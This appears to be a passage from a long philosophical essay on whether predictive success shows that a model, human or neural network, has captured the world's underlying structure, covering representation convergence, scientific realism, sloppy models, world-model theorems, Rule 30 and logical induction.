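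Part of the increase was an artifact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) showed that similarity scores depend on how many numbers a network uses for each item and how many layers it has. Comparing every layer of one 30-layer network with every layer of another gives 900 scores, and the best of them will be high partly by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to estimate how much similarity chance alone would produce, then corrected the scores accordingly. After the correction, the trend toward the same overall geometry largely disappeared, but the trend toward the same close neighbors remained. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it, models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors but not on the distances between them. For example, two models might both place "cat" nearest to "dog" but disagree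 about how much farther away "car" is.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that the way Gröger and colleagues corrected for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend in overall geometry, so whether models converge on the same overall geometry is still an open question. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that agreement between vision and language models still increases with capability in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But this agreement is well below that between two models of the same kind.

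Others question what the agreement would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but objects that reality is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This is a good objection to some of the wording, but not to the more modest claim that models learn similar statistics about whatever produces their data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment may be chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow. Chance explains the agreement about neighbors less convincingly, because that agreement remained after the correction for chance.

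A larger problem is that the networks are not independent, because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what to put in both. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models and their capacity probably don't fully explain the alignment, since a representation also depends on the data. The experiments therefore support convergence among systems that learn from human records, but they are much weaker evidence about minds with other senses or at other scales.

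### Choosing features and creating them

Minds that keep different features do not necessarily disagree. In the pixel game, one agent can know that the top half contains 12 black pixels while the other knows that the rim contains 9. Both statements can be true of the same grid. The agents' goals explain why they counted different regions but do not affect whether the statements are true.

The same applies to gliders. An observer with unlimited computing time doesn't need the concept, but the five cells will still be in their new place after four steps, however much computing time the observer has.

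Observers can lose objectivity when they mistake their own limits for features of the world. For example, someone who doesn't know the seed of a pseudorandom string might wrongly conclude that no cause or rule produced it. They would be right, however, to say that no observer with their resources can tell the string from coin tosses. That claim mentions observers, but its truth doesn't depend on who makes it, and even someone who knows the seed can accept it.

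Things can also look like a group only because of where the observer is. The stars of Orion look close together from Earth because they lie in similar directions, but Bellatrix is about 250 light-years away and Rigel more than 800, so a prediction that they orbit each other would fail. Temperature is different because it supports predictions about thermometers, melting ice and chemical reactions that were not used to choose it as a feature.

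If Wolfram's theory were correct, it would be a greater threat to objectivity, because relativity itself would partly describe how we sample the ruliad. But it would not support the conclusion that limited minds can make no justified claims about fundamental structure, since the theory is itself a claim about that structure and was proposed by a limited mind.

Models can also converge because they share a limitation, so convergence doesn't prove that they are right. Two black-and-white cameras, for example, can both record a blue door and a gray door as the same shade. Natural latents are better evidence, because the theorem covers every model that makes the same predictions and satisfies mediation, however strange its other concepts are. Those other concepts can still differ. Alice and Bob may agree about the temperature of a gas and every measurement anyone has made of it, but disagree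 about what the gas is made of.

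## Does correct prediction show that a model has the underlying structure right?

If Alice and Bob disagree about what a gas is made of, at least one of them is wrong despite making correct predictions. Scientific realists think this is rare in mature sciences, because they hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, even about things nobody can observe. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this in 1975, when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". For example, engineers design electron microscopes on the assumption that electrons exist and behave in certain ways. If nothing like electrons existed, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that the microscopes work. This no-miracles argument directly challenges step 5, because if it is right, predictive success supports claims about hidden structure.

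The philosopher Bas van Fraassen replied in 1980 that success has a simpler explanation. Scientists drop theories that fail, so the ones that remain are successful. Such selection can produce an impressive record without insight. If 1,024 people each predict a different sequence of ten coin tosses, one of them will get all ten right. But that person has only an even chance of predicting the eleventh. So selection explains why current theories fit the evidence scientists used to choose them, but not why a theory keeps passing new kinds of tests.

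### Successful theories that were false

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that he considered both successful and false. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of burning and the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Such lists are the basis of the pessimistic induction, the argument that today's successful theories are probably false because many successful theories of the past turned out to be.

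Laplace's work on sound shows how a false belief can accompany a correct prediction. Newton's formula gives a speed of about 290 meters per second in air at room temperature, but the true speed is about 343. Laplace realized that a sound wave compresses the air too quickly for the resulting heat to escape, which makes the air springier, and his correction removed the discrepancy. He thought of this heat as a fluid called caloric. No such fluid exists, but his correction depends only on how much compression warms the air.

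Many realists give the same answer for other theories on the list, arguing that these theories succeeded because of the parts that were right. This argument is vulnerable to hindsight, because once a theory has been rejected, it is easy to credit its success to the parts that survived. The philosopher Kyle Stanford therefore asks realists to identify in advance which parts of current theories will last.

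### What survived the loss of the ether

The ether is the hardest case on Laudan's list, because the theory that relied on it made precise and surprising predictions. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a French Academy of Sciences competition. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, showed that the theory implied a bright spot at the center of a small disk's shadow, which he thought absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot.

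Fresnel believed that light consists of vibrations in the ether, an elastic substance that fills all of space. A few years later he worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. Suppose a ray hits a pane of glass and its vibrations are parallel to the surface. Let I, R and X be the strengths of the incoming, reflected and transmitted waves, which for Fresnel were the speeds of the vibrating ether particles. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the glass, and r the same angle for the ray inside the glass. Fresnel assumed that the ether on both sides of the surface moves together and that no energy is lost:

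I + R = X

(I² − R²) / tan i = X² / tan r

The tangents account for the width of the beams and for the speed of light and density of the ether in air and in glass. Solving the two equations gives

R / I = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r).

For vibrations at right angles to these, Fresnel found a reflected share of tan(i − r) / tan(i + r), apart from the sign. When a ray strikes ordinary glass at about 56 degrees, i + r is exactly 90 degrees. The second formula then gives zero reflection, while the first gives a reflection of about 15 percent of the light's energy. The reflected light therefore vibrates in only one direction, which is why a photographer's polarizing filter can remove reflections from a shop window.

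In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell identified light as an electromagnetic wave, and after Einstein's work of 1905 physicists gave up the ether but kept Fresnel's equations. In the modern derivation, I, R and X are strengths of the electric field. The fields along the surface have to match on both sides and energy is still conserved, so the two starting equations are the same as Fresnel's, and so is the result.

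In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall used this case to defend structural realism, the view that successful theories are right about structure, meaning the relations their equations express, but should not be trusted about the nature of the things related. On this view, Fresnel's theory succeeded because it correctly described how the vibrations are related, even though there is no ether to vibrate.

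Fresnel's case is unusual, as Worrall acknowledged, because old equations more often survive only as approximations, as Newton's law of gravitation does in Einstein's theory. A deeper objection goes back to the mathematician Max Newman, who argued in 1928 that claims about pure structure are almost empty. For example, the claim that some relation puts five objects in order is true of any five objects, because one can list them. Structural realists therefore have to specify which relations they mean. They can in Fresnel's case, where the relations connect angles with measurable brightness, but an instrumentalist would accept those relations too.

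An equation's survival also isn't a sign that it is fundamental. Fresnel's equations treat glass as a continuous material, although it is made of atoms. They have lasted because their success doesn't depend on the atomic details.

### Different structures with the same predictions

Fresnel's ether and Maxwell's fields are different structures that lead to the same formula for reflection. When the evidence fits several theories, philosophers say it underdetermines the choice between them. This is often temporary. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity give nearly the same orbits for most planets, but better measurements can distinguish between them.

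Some models with different structures may always make the same predictions. Newton believed in absolute space, so for him a universe at rest differed from one in which everything drifts in the same direction at a constant speed. But his laws imply that no experiment could tell the two apart. Physicists resolved this case by giving up absolute rest, which the predictions did not depend on.

Quantum mechanics is a harder case. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have exact positions, and a wave guides them. On the many-worlds interpretation, there are no such particles, and every outcome occurs. Both accounts reproduce the standard predictions, so even complete predictive success would not show which one is right. But they share a lot, including the wave and the equation for how it changes, and the evidence can support this shared part while leaving the rest open.

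### Models whose details hardly matter

Underdetermination also occurs within a single model, when very different settings of its parameters give almost the same predictions. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two radioactive substances, and a detector measures only the total amount left after a time t:

f(t) = e^(−at) + e^(−bt)

The parameters are the decay rates a and b. If both rise from 1 to 1.1, the prediction shifts by up to 3.5 percent of the original total. If one rises to 1.1 and the other falls to 0.9, the shift is at most 0.3 percent. The data can therefore determine the average of the two rates fairly well, but constrain the difference between them only weakly.

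A combination of parameters that strongly affects the predictions is stiff, and one that hardly affects them is sloppy. A sloppy model has many parameters but only a few stiff combinations. Researchers find them with the Fisher information matrix, whose entries are

gᵢⱼ = (1/σ²) Σ (∂fₘ/∂θᵢ)(∂fₘ/∂θⱼ), summing over all predictions fₘ.

Here θᵢ and θⱼ are parameters and σ is the measurement error. The matrix has a set of special directions, each a combination of parameters. Each direction has a number that measures how strongly the predictions respond to changes along it. In sloppy models these numbers typically range over many powers of ten.

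For example, one model of how cells respond to a growth signal has 15 differential equations and 48 parameters. In 2014, Mark Transtrum and Peng Qiu reduced it to six equations and 12 parameters. In the full model, a protein called C3G affects another called Erk through three intermediate proteins, a chain with eight parameters. In the reduced model, C3G affects Erk directly, with a single parameter. Someone with only the reduced model could still predict the cell's response without knowing that the three intermediate proteins exist.

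Sloppiness helps explain how a small mind can predict a complicated system, since the mind has to get only the stiff combinations right. The philosopher David Freeborn considers this at best a partial explanation of the success of science, because it leaves open why so many real systems are sloppy. Mathematicians' partial answer is that models must be sloppy if their predictions vary smoothly enough with the experimental conditions. That still leaves the question of why so many real systems are smooth in this way.

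Freeborn also argues that sloppiness supports only a minimal realism. If scientists add detail to the model, the stiff combinations should keep their values, so it is reasonable to believe in those values and some relations between them. But their meaning can change. The single parameter linking C3G to Erk looks like the rate of one reaction, but in the full model it summarizes a whole chain of reactions. The right theory also may not be a more detailed version of the current model, just as general relativity was not Newton's law with a few extra terms. Freeborn finds the same weakness in similar arguments about effective theories in physics.

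A correct prediction seems to support the parts of a model that the prediction depends on, which makes the no-miracles argument more precise. The better the model would have predicted with different details, the less evidence its success provides for the details it has.

### A network that predicts orbits

Researchers can test the connection between prediction and structure directly in neural networks, because they can choose the law that generates the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits would also learn Newton's law of force. Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later derived the ellipses from his law, which also applies to tides and falling rocks.

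Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet would stay where it was.

Next they trained the network a little further on related tasks. A student who knows Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to work out the forces on a planet. The network received 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system and predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. The true law is

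F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not even include the distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law all five times.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the network received only positions, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses, but it did no better.

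Networks trained on records of the board game Othello almost always chose legal moves. When further trained to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. This suggests that such networks coarse-grain by the immediate future, grouping together boards that allow the same next moves. That is enough to predict legal moves, but two boards that allow the same moves now can lead to different games later.

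In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with planets to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbors. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it could hardly compute distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training data so the network would learn to tolerate its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

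With the last 100 positions, the network computed the size and shape of the ellipse. A simple linear formula could recover these from its internal activity almost perfectly, but recovered the force less well. With only the last two positions, the reverse was true. There is a good reason for this. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

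A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict well without computing something like the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

Although the network with the ellipses captured the force less well, it made better predictions, because errors average out over 100 positions but not over two. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a model of the world but not sufficient. They also note that their method can find a force only if researchers already know to look for it, and that it does not show that the network has anything like Newton's equation.

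The network with the ellipses had the orbits right, because ellipses follow exactly from Newton's law for a single planet and its star. It had learned a consequence of the law but not the law itself. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would be misleading, but the force law would still apply.

### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

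In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the full state, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such series. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that someone who knows only what the agent chooses to do can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

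√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is one half, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.075. With series a hundred times as long, it is at most 0.0075.

The proof infers what an agent knows from the choices it makes. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that is easy to follow. Suppose a robot knows how likely a button is to open a door, and someone else wants to find out. They let the robot choose between two goals, having the door open exactly five times in ten presses or exactly six times. A perfect robot picks the likelier goal, and six is likelier than five only if the probability that a press opens the door is above 6/11. Seven is likelier than six only if that probability is above 7/11. So if the robot prefers six to both five and seven, the probability is between about 55 and 64 percent.

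An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, we can't use its choices to usefully narrow down these probabilities.

The assumption that the agent is competent at every goal is strong. Lu and colleagues proved that an imperfect agent that acts only on the current state and its goal cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed limit as goals become more complex. They therefore derive guarantees for single transitions, based on the goals the agent handles well. The method can still work when the assumption fails. In an environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability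 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random.

The theorem is compatible with the orbit network's failure for two reasons. First, the network only had to predict the next position of a planet that nobody disturbed. Steering a spacecraft into many different orbits would also require knowing how each push changes its path.

The second is that the theorem's "world model" is a table of probabilities, like the one for the frog on its lily pads, which is much less than a law like Newton's. Such a table can be accurate without explaining why the frog jumps. It can even leave open what causes what. Suppose two lamps always light up together. Richens and colleagues point out that the same table of transitions can fit a world in which the first lamp switches on the second and a world in which the second switches on the first. The agent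 can achieve all its goals without knowing which is true, though it would need to know this if someone might unscrew one of the bulbs.

### Does evolution favor accurate perception?

Natural selection favors accurate perception only when it helps animals survive and reproduce. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman concludes that human perception is probably not accurate at all. In *Objects of consciousness*, he and Chetan Prakash compare perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon doesn't mean that the file itself is blue and rectangular. Similarly, they argue that someone who sees a lion should take it seriously, but that whatever triggers the experience almost surely doesn't resemble a lion.

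The argument rests on a theorem called "fitness beats truth", which compares two strategies. As *Functional contextual implementation of an evolutionary, entropy-based, and embodied free energy framework* describes them, the truth strategy finds the most probable state of the world behind each sensation and acts as if that state were certain. The fitness-only strategy weights the payoff of each possible state by its probability.

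Suppose an animal can search a red bush or a green one. The red bush has a 40 percent chance of holding berries, worth 10 points, a 30 percent chance of being empty, and a 30 percent chance of holding only rotten fruit. The last two outcomes are worth nothing. The green bush has a 60 percent chance of holding nuts, worth 8 points, and otherwise holds berries. An animal using the truth strategy assumes the red bush holds berries and the green one holds nuts, so it chooses red and earns 4 points on average. An animal using the fitness-only strategy chooses green and earns 8.8 on average.

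The theorem assumes that payoffs are assigned to states of the world at random. If an animal can have |X| different sensations, the chance that the fitness-only strategy does strictly better is then at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1).

The formula gives 98 percent for 100 sensations. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* gives the example of a single-celled organism that senses only light or dark. The formula gives a negative value for these two sensations, so it provides no guarantee.

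The theorem is correct, but the names of the strategies are misleading. The fitness-only strategy uses the probability of every possible state of the world, while the truth strategy keeps only the most likely one. The winning strategy therefore uses more information about the world. Hoffman could answer that evolution might wire the animal to prefer green without using probabilities, which would work as long as the payoffs stayed the same.

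Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) make a related argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* about whether structures in perception also exist in the world. They prove that randomly chosen payoffs almost never preserve such structures when there are many possible states. For example, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different payoffs to ten amounts of water, and more water always means a higher payoff in only one of them. An animal that perceived only payoffs might experience a drought and a flood as the same thing, since both are bad for it.

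But real payoffs are not random. Slightly more water usually has slightly different effects, and an animal uses the same information for many purposes. Marlene Berke and colleagues made the second point in 2022. A person might want a stick as firewood at one moment and as a weapon at the next, but the stick looks the same both times. A perceptual system that stays the same while goals vary has to represent features that matter for all of them, such as length and weight. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between accurate and merely useful perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which a wide range of goals also requires an agent to model its environment accurately.

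The reply depends on perception being inflexible, since an animal that could rebuild its senses for every task would not need accurate ones. It also covers only features that mattered to some goal. Our ancestors needed to tell a long stick from a short one, but nothing they did depended on whether wood is made of atoms, so evidence about atoms has to come from experiments.

### Successes that count for more

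Some correct predictions are better evidence than others that a model has the underlying structure right, because fewer wrong models would have produced them. One kind is a novel prediction, which concerns something that played no part in building the theory. Fresnel, for example, had not designed his theory to produce a bright spot in a shadow. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law and small irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position.

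Le Verrier later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's law implies, and predicted a planet close to the sun. No such planet exists. General relativity explains the discrepancy, which is about 43 arcseconds per century. Finding Neptune was good evidence that Newton's law is very accurate far from the sun, but not that it is exact where gravity is stronger.

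Interventions can reveal causes that passive prediction cannot. A falling barometer predicts storms well, but pushing its needle down by hand does not cause one. The philosopher Ian Hacking came to believe in electrons when he learned that experimenters were spraying them onto a metal ball to change its charge. To use something as a tool to affect something else, people must know at least some of its causal properties, even if their theory about its nature later turns out to be wrong.

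A model that has the right law should also keep working when conditions change. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with networks like the one Vafa and colleagues had trained. One version predicted each planet's movement relative to its star and learned to anticipate changes in its own internal representation. After a little training on forces, this version scored an average of 0.54 at predicting their direction, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.41 and 0.27. The force always points toward the star, whatever its mass, so a model with Newton's law would have scored close to 1 in both tests.

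Even among these networks, more accurate predictions did not always follow physical laws more closely. Letting a network use the distances and relative motion between bodies reduced its average squared error in position by more than two thirds, but made its predicted orbits worse at conserving angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit.

Testing a model with novel predictions, interventions and changed conditions can show that it has only found patterns in its data. These tests cannot help us choose between theories like Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds, as long as both predict the same result for every experiment.

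## Can a limited mind know the fundamental laws exactly?

Even when no experiment can distinguish between two theories, one of them may be exactly right. Someone who believes that theory has an exact model of the law, even if they can't prove it. The five-step argument would rule this out, but its first steps don't address whether a mind can hold an exact model of the law. Step 2 is about storing the world's state and computing its consequences. A mind that can do neither may still be able to store the law, if the law is short.

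Emmy would be such a mind if she knew the true physics and initial conditions of her universe but could work out their consequences only roughly. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this case in *Embedded World-Models*, the part of their survey about agents smaller than their worlds, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of artificial agents at the time. They consider the case realistic because people live with approximations all the time, but it does not fit the standard Bayesian account, in which an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

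### A file that nobody can unpack

Comparing physics to a JPEG file makes Emmy's case easy to overlook, because a JPEG file has permanently lost some of the picture. The theory of everything that one of shminux's readers had in mind would be lossless, like a zip file, from which a computer can restore every bit. A zip file holds all its contents even if it is so large, and the computer so slow, that nobody ever sees them.

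In an online discussion of maps and territories, someone remarked that the laws of physics and the universe's initial conditions could be written on a piece of paper. That description would be complete, even though no agent in the universe could work out everything that follows from it. The agent's calculation would itself be part of the universe's history. Wolpert's self-simulating computer can work out a single moment, but only after that moment has passed.

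If the laws involve chance, the paper would also have to include the outcome of every chance event to be lossless. The laws can be exact without those outcomes. Someone who knows that a coin has exactly a 90% chance of landing heads on each toss, and that the tosses are independent, knows the law of the tosses completely.

Whether the exact laws would fit on a piece of paper depends on the universe. Another of shminux's readers imagined a universe in which physicists find many patterns that hold most of the time and then get stuck, with no simple order underneath. If the exact laws of that universe were too long for any brain to store, its inhabitants could know only approximate ones. So the argument needs a premise about how long the laws are, as well as the premise that minds are small.

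### Eight entries and an unknown future

Wolfram's Rule 30 is an example of a law that anyone can memorize. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the whole law is this table:

| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's next color | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 30. If the world starts with one black cell, a person who has learned the table knows both the exact law and the exact initial state. But they do not know whether the center column ever starts to repeat. This is the first of Wolfram's three prize questions, all of which were still open seven years after he announced them, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a web page from October 2026.

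The billion cells that Wolfram's team has computed can't settle the question. He gives the example of a four-color rule whose center column looks random for about 250 steps, then keeps a single color for at least the next million.

A proof can sometimes establish what no simulation could. In Rule 30, the colors of a cell, its right neighbor and the cell below it determine the color of its left neighbor. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) uses this to show that if the center cell stayed white forever, there would have to be a black cell at every odd distance to its left, beyond some point, and if it stayed black, at every even distance. But when the pattern grows from one black cell, each row has only finitely many black cells, so the center column can't settle on one color. A small mind can therefore know something about infinitely many future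 rows. It is still unknown whether the column could end up alternating between black and white.

Another partial result limits one kind of shortcut. For some sequences, a very simple machine can find the nth term by reading n in binary, one digit at a time. The Thue–Morse sequence, for example, needs a machine with only two internal states, because its nth term depends only on whether n has an odd or even number of 1s in binary. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of this kind for Rule 30's center column, reading from the last digit to the first, would need at least 8,191 states, if one exists at all.

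Other tables of the same size have consequences far easier to compute. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a formula for the number of black cells in each row of Rule 22, also started from one black cell. Row m has 2^k black cells if m is even and 3 × 2^k if m is odd, where k is the number of 1s in the binary form of m/2 rounded down. Row one million, for example, has 128 black cells. Nobody has found a comparable formula for Rule 30. So the length of a law does not determine how hard its consequences are to compute.

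Rule 110 shows that an embedded agent could have the exact law of its own world. The rule can carry out any computation, so a tiny part of a world that follows it could be a computer, built from patterns of cells, with all eight entries of the rule stored in its memory.

The computer could not answer every question about its world. As *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) explains, no general method can determine from the table and a starting row whether a given pattern will ever appear. Using many processors at once would probably not make prediction much faster. If parallel processors could speed up Rule 110 enormously, they could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that they can, but this is unproven. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes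 from Rule 110 that eight simple entries can rule out shortcuts.

### Testing a law without its consequences

A law whose consequences nobody can compute is hard to test. In Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis assigns a probability to each possible observation, and an observation shifts belief toward the hypotheses that made it more probable. Suppose someone sees a long column of black and white cells and wonders whether it comes from Rule 30 or from coin tosses. If the cells come from coin tosses, the trillionth has a 50 percent chance of being black. Under Rule 30 the chance is either 0 or 100 percent, but a person who can't do the calculation doesn't know which. If the cell is black, they can't tell whether this refutes Rule 30 or doubles the odds in its favor.

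They can test the early cells, though, because those are easy to compute. Each correct prediction doubles the odds, so twenty in a row multiply them by about a million. If they can see whole rows, they can do even better, because two successive rows of a hundred randomly colored cells will almost certainly contain all eight entries of the table.

Physicists also test a theory through the consequences they can compute. In 1973 they formulated quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons. They needed supercomputers to calculate the proton's mass from the theory to within a few percent, and did not succeed until 2008. In the meantime, they tested the theory in high-energy collisions, where the force is weaker and the calculations are easier.

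A calculation can also turn an old observation into new evidence. Astronomers had known for decades about a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. In 1915, Einstein calculated that general relativity accounted for it, which greatly strengthened the case for his theory.

Einstein's uncertainty before the calculation was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from a theory. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this from uncertainty about facts that have to be observed, using the example of people who know a computer's program but not its output. If the output depends on a coin toss they didn't see, they have to go and look, but if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, they only have to think for longer.

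Ordinary probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

MIRI's essay explains that no program can assign probabilities that are consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory, a result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Starting with imperfect computable probabilities and correcting them whenever someone proves a theorem does not solve the problem, because the probabilities can swing back and forth forever.

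### Betting on what follows

Logical induction, the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30 percent. Each day, a slow but reliable process proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

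Suppose a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7 keeps selling for 20 cents as n grows. About one in ten of the digits computed so far is a 7. A trader who sells one share for each new digit collects 20 cents every time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents. The price has to fall to about 10 cents to stop this. If an efficient method could predict the digits better, some trader would use it to make money until the prices reflected its predictions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) generalizes this argument to any pattern in logic that a polynomial-time method can identify. Traders can profit from such a pattern until the prices reflect it.

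Garrabrant and colleagues also constructed an algorithm that sets such prices. It combines all the efficient traders into a single firm, gives each a limited budget, and gives traders later on the list less and less weight. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^−n dollars, however the undecided statements turn out. The firm's total gain then stays below

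1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar.

If any one of the traders could make unlimited profits, the firm could too, so none of them can.

The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and most of its guarantees concern the long run. In general, no program can compute how long that is. Suppose a program could calculate deadlines for any statement such that, if the statement was provable, its price would stay above 90 percent after the first deadline, above 99 percent after the second, and so on. One could then determine whether any statement was provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. An unprovable statement would eventually miss one, because its price never approaches 100 percent. But no program can determine provability in theories this strong, so none can calculate the deadlines.

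For someone who knows Rule 30, logical induction would supply the missing prediction about the trillionth cell. If the column is as unpredictable as it looks, the prediction would be about 50 percent, the same as for a coin, so seeing the cell would favor neither hypothesis. Logical induction lets a limited reasoner compare hypotheses without knowing all their consequences, but the reasoner still can't get evidence from an observation if they can't do the relevant calculation.

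### When the true law is not on the list

A Bayesian reasoner can compare only the hypotheses it considers. Realizability, the assumption that one of them is true, matters less for prediction than for finding the underlying structure.

Let π(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, and h(e) the probability that h gives to the whole series of observations e. The reasoner's own probability for e is an average over all its hypotheses, so it can't be smaller than the contribution of any one of them:

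P(e) = Σ π(h) h(e) ≥ π(h) h(e)

A standard measure of a predictor's loss is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. Taking logarithms gives

log₂ 1/P(e) ≤ log₂ 1/h(e) + log₂ 1/π(h).

The reasoner's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most log₂ 1/π(h) bits, however long the observations continue.

For example, suppose a reasoner knows that its world follows one of Wolfram's 256 rules and considers them equally likely. It sees each row and predicts the next, cell by cell. When it meets a combination of three colors for the first time, half the remaining rules predict black and half predict white, so it gives each color a 50 percent chance and loses one bit. After that, it always gets this combination right. Once it has seen all eight combinations, it knows the rule and has lost eight bits in total, which equals log₂ 256.

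The bound holds even if every hypothesis is false. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60 percent of the time or 40 percent of the time, and starts out considering them equally likely. The reasoner's loss will never exceed that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit. But if 1,000 tosses produce 500 heads, the loss of each hypothesis is 29 bits more than that of the truth. The reasoner will also keep switching between the two hypotheses forever. Whenever there have been ten more heads than tails, it favors the 60 percent hypothesis by 58 to 1, and it will eventually favor the other just as strongly, when there have been ten more tails than heads.

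According to MIRI's essay, a reasoner without realizability can also be wrong about hidden quantities and causes. This can happen even when its predictions are as good as possible. Suppose a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high, but the reasoner considers only hypotheses in which the scale is accurate on average. If a man weighs 70 kilograms, the reasoner will become certain that he weighs 72, and more readings from the same scale will never correct the error. Similarly, if a hidden switch controls two lamps that always light up together, a reasoner that assumes one lamp must switch on the other will predict them perfectly but be wrong about the cause.

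A small mind can more easily include the true law among the hypotheses it considers than the true state. There are only 256 rules for elementary cellular automata, but a row of a million cells has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Even so, a mind that could represent the true law may never think of it. No physicist in 1850 was considering quantum mechanics, so every theory of matter they could have listed was wrong.

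Sometimes the reasoner can tell from its observations that the list is incomplete. If a world's true rule depends on five cells, the observations will eventually contradict all of Wolfram's 256 rules, which depend on only three. But hypotheses that allow for chance, like the two about the coin, never contradict the data outright, so the reasoner has to notice that even its best hypothesis predicts worse than it should.

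### Laws that nobody can prove shortest

If the best theory is the shortest lossless description of the data, we generally can't prove that we have found it. Gregory Chaitin showed why in the 1970s. A program can search through all the proofs that a given set of mathematical axioms allows, until it finds a proof that no program shorter than a million bits can print a particular string. It then prints that string and stops. This search program might be only 10,000 bits long, so if it ever printed the string, it would show that the proven statement was false. Therefore, if the axioms prove only true statements, the search never succeeds.

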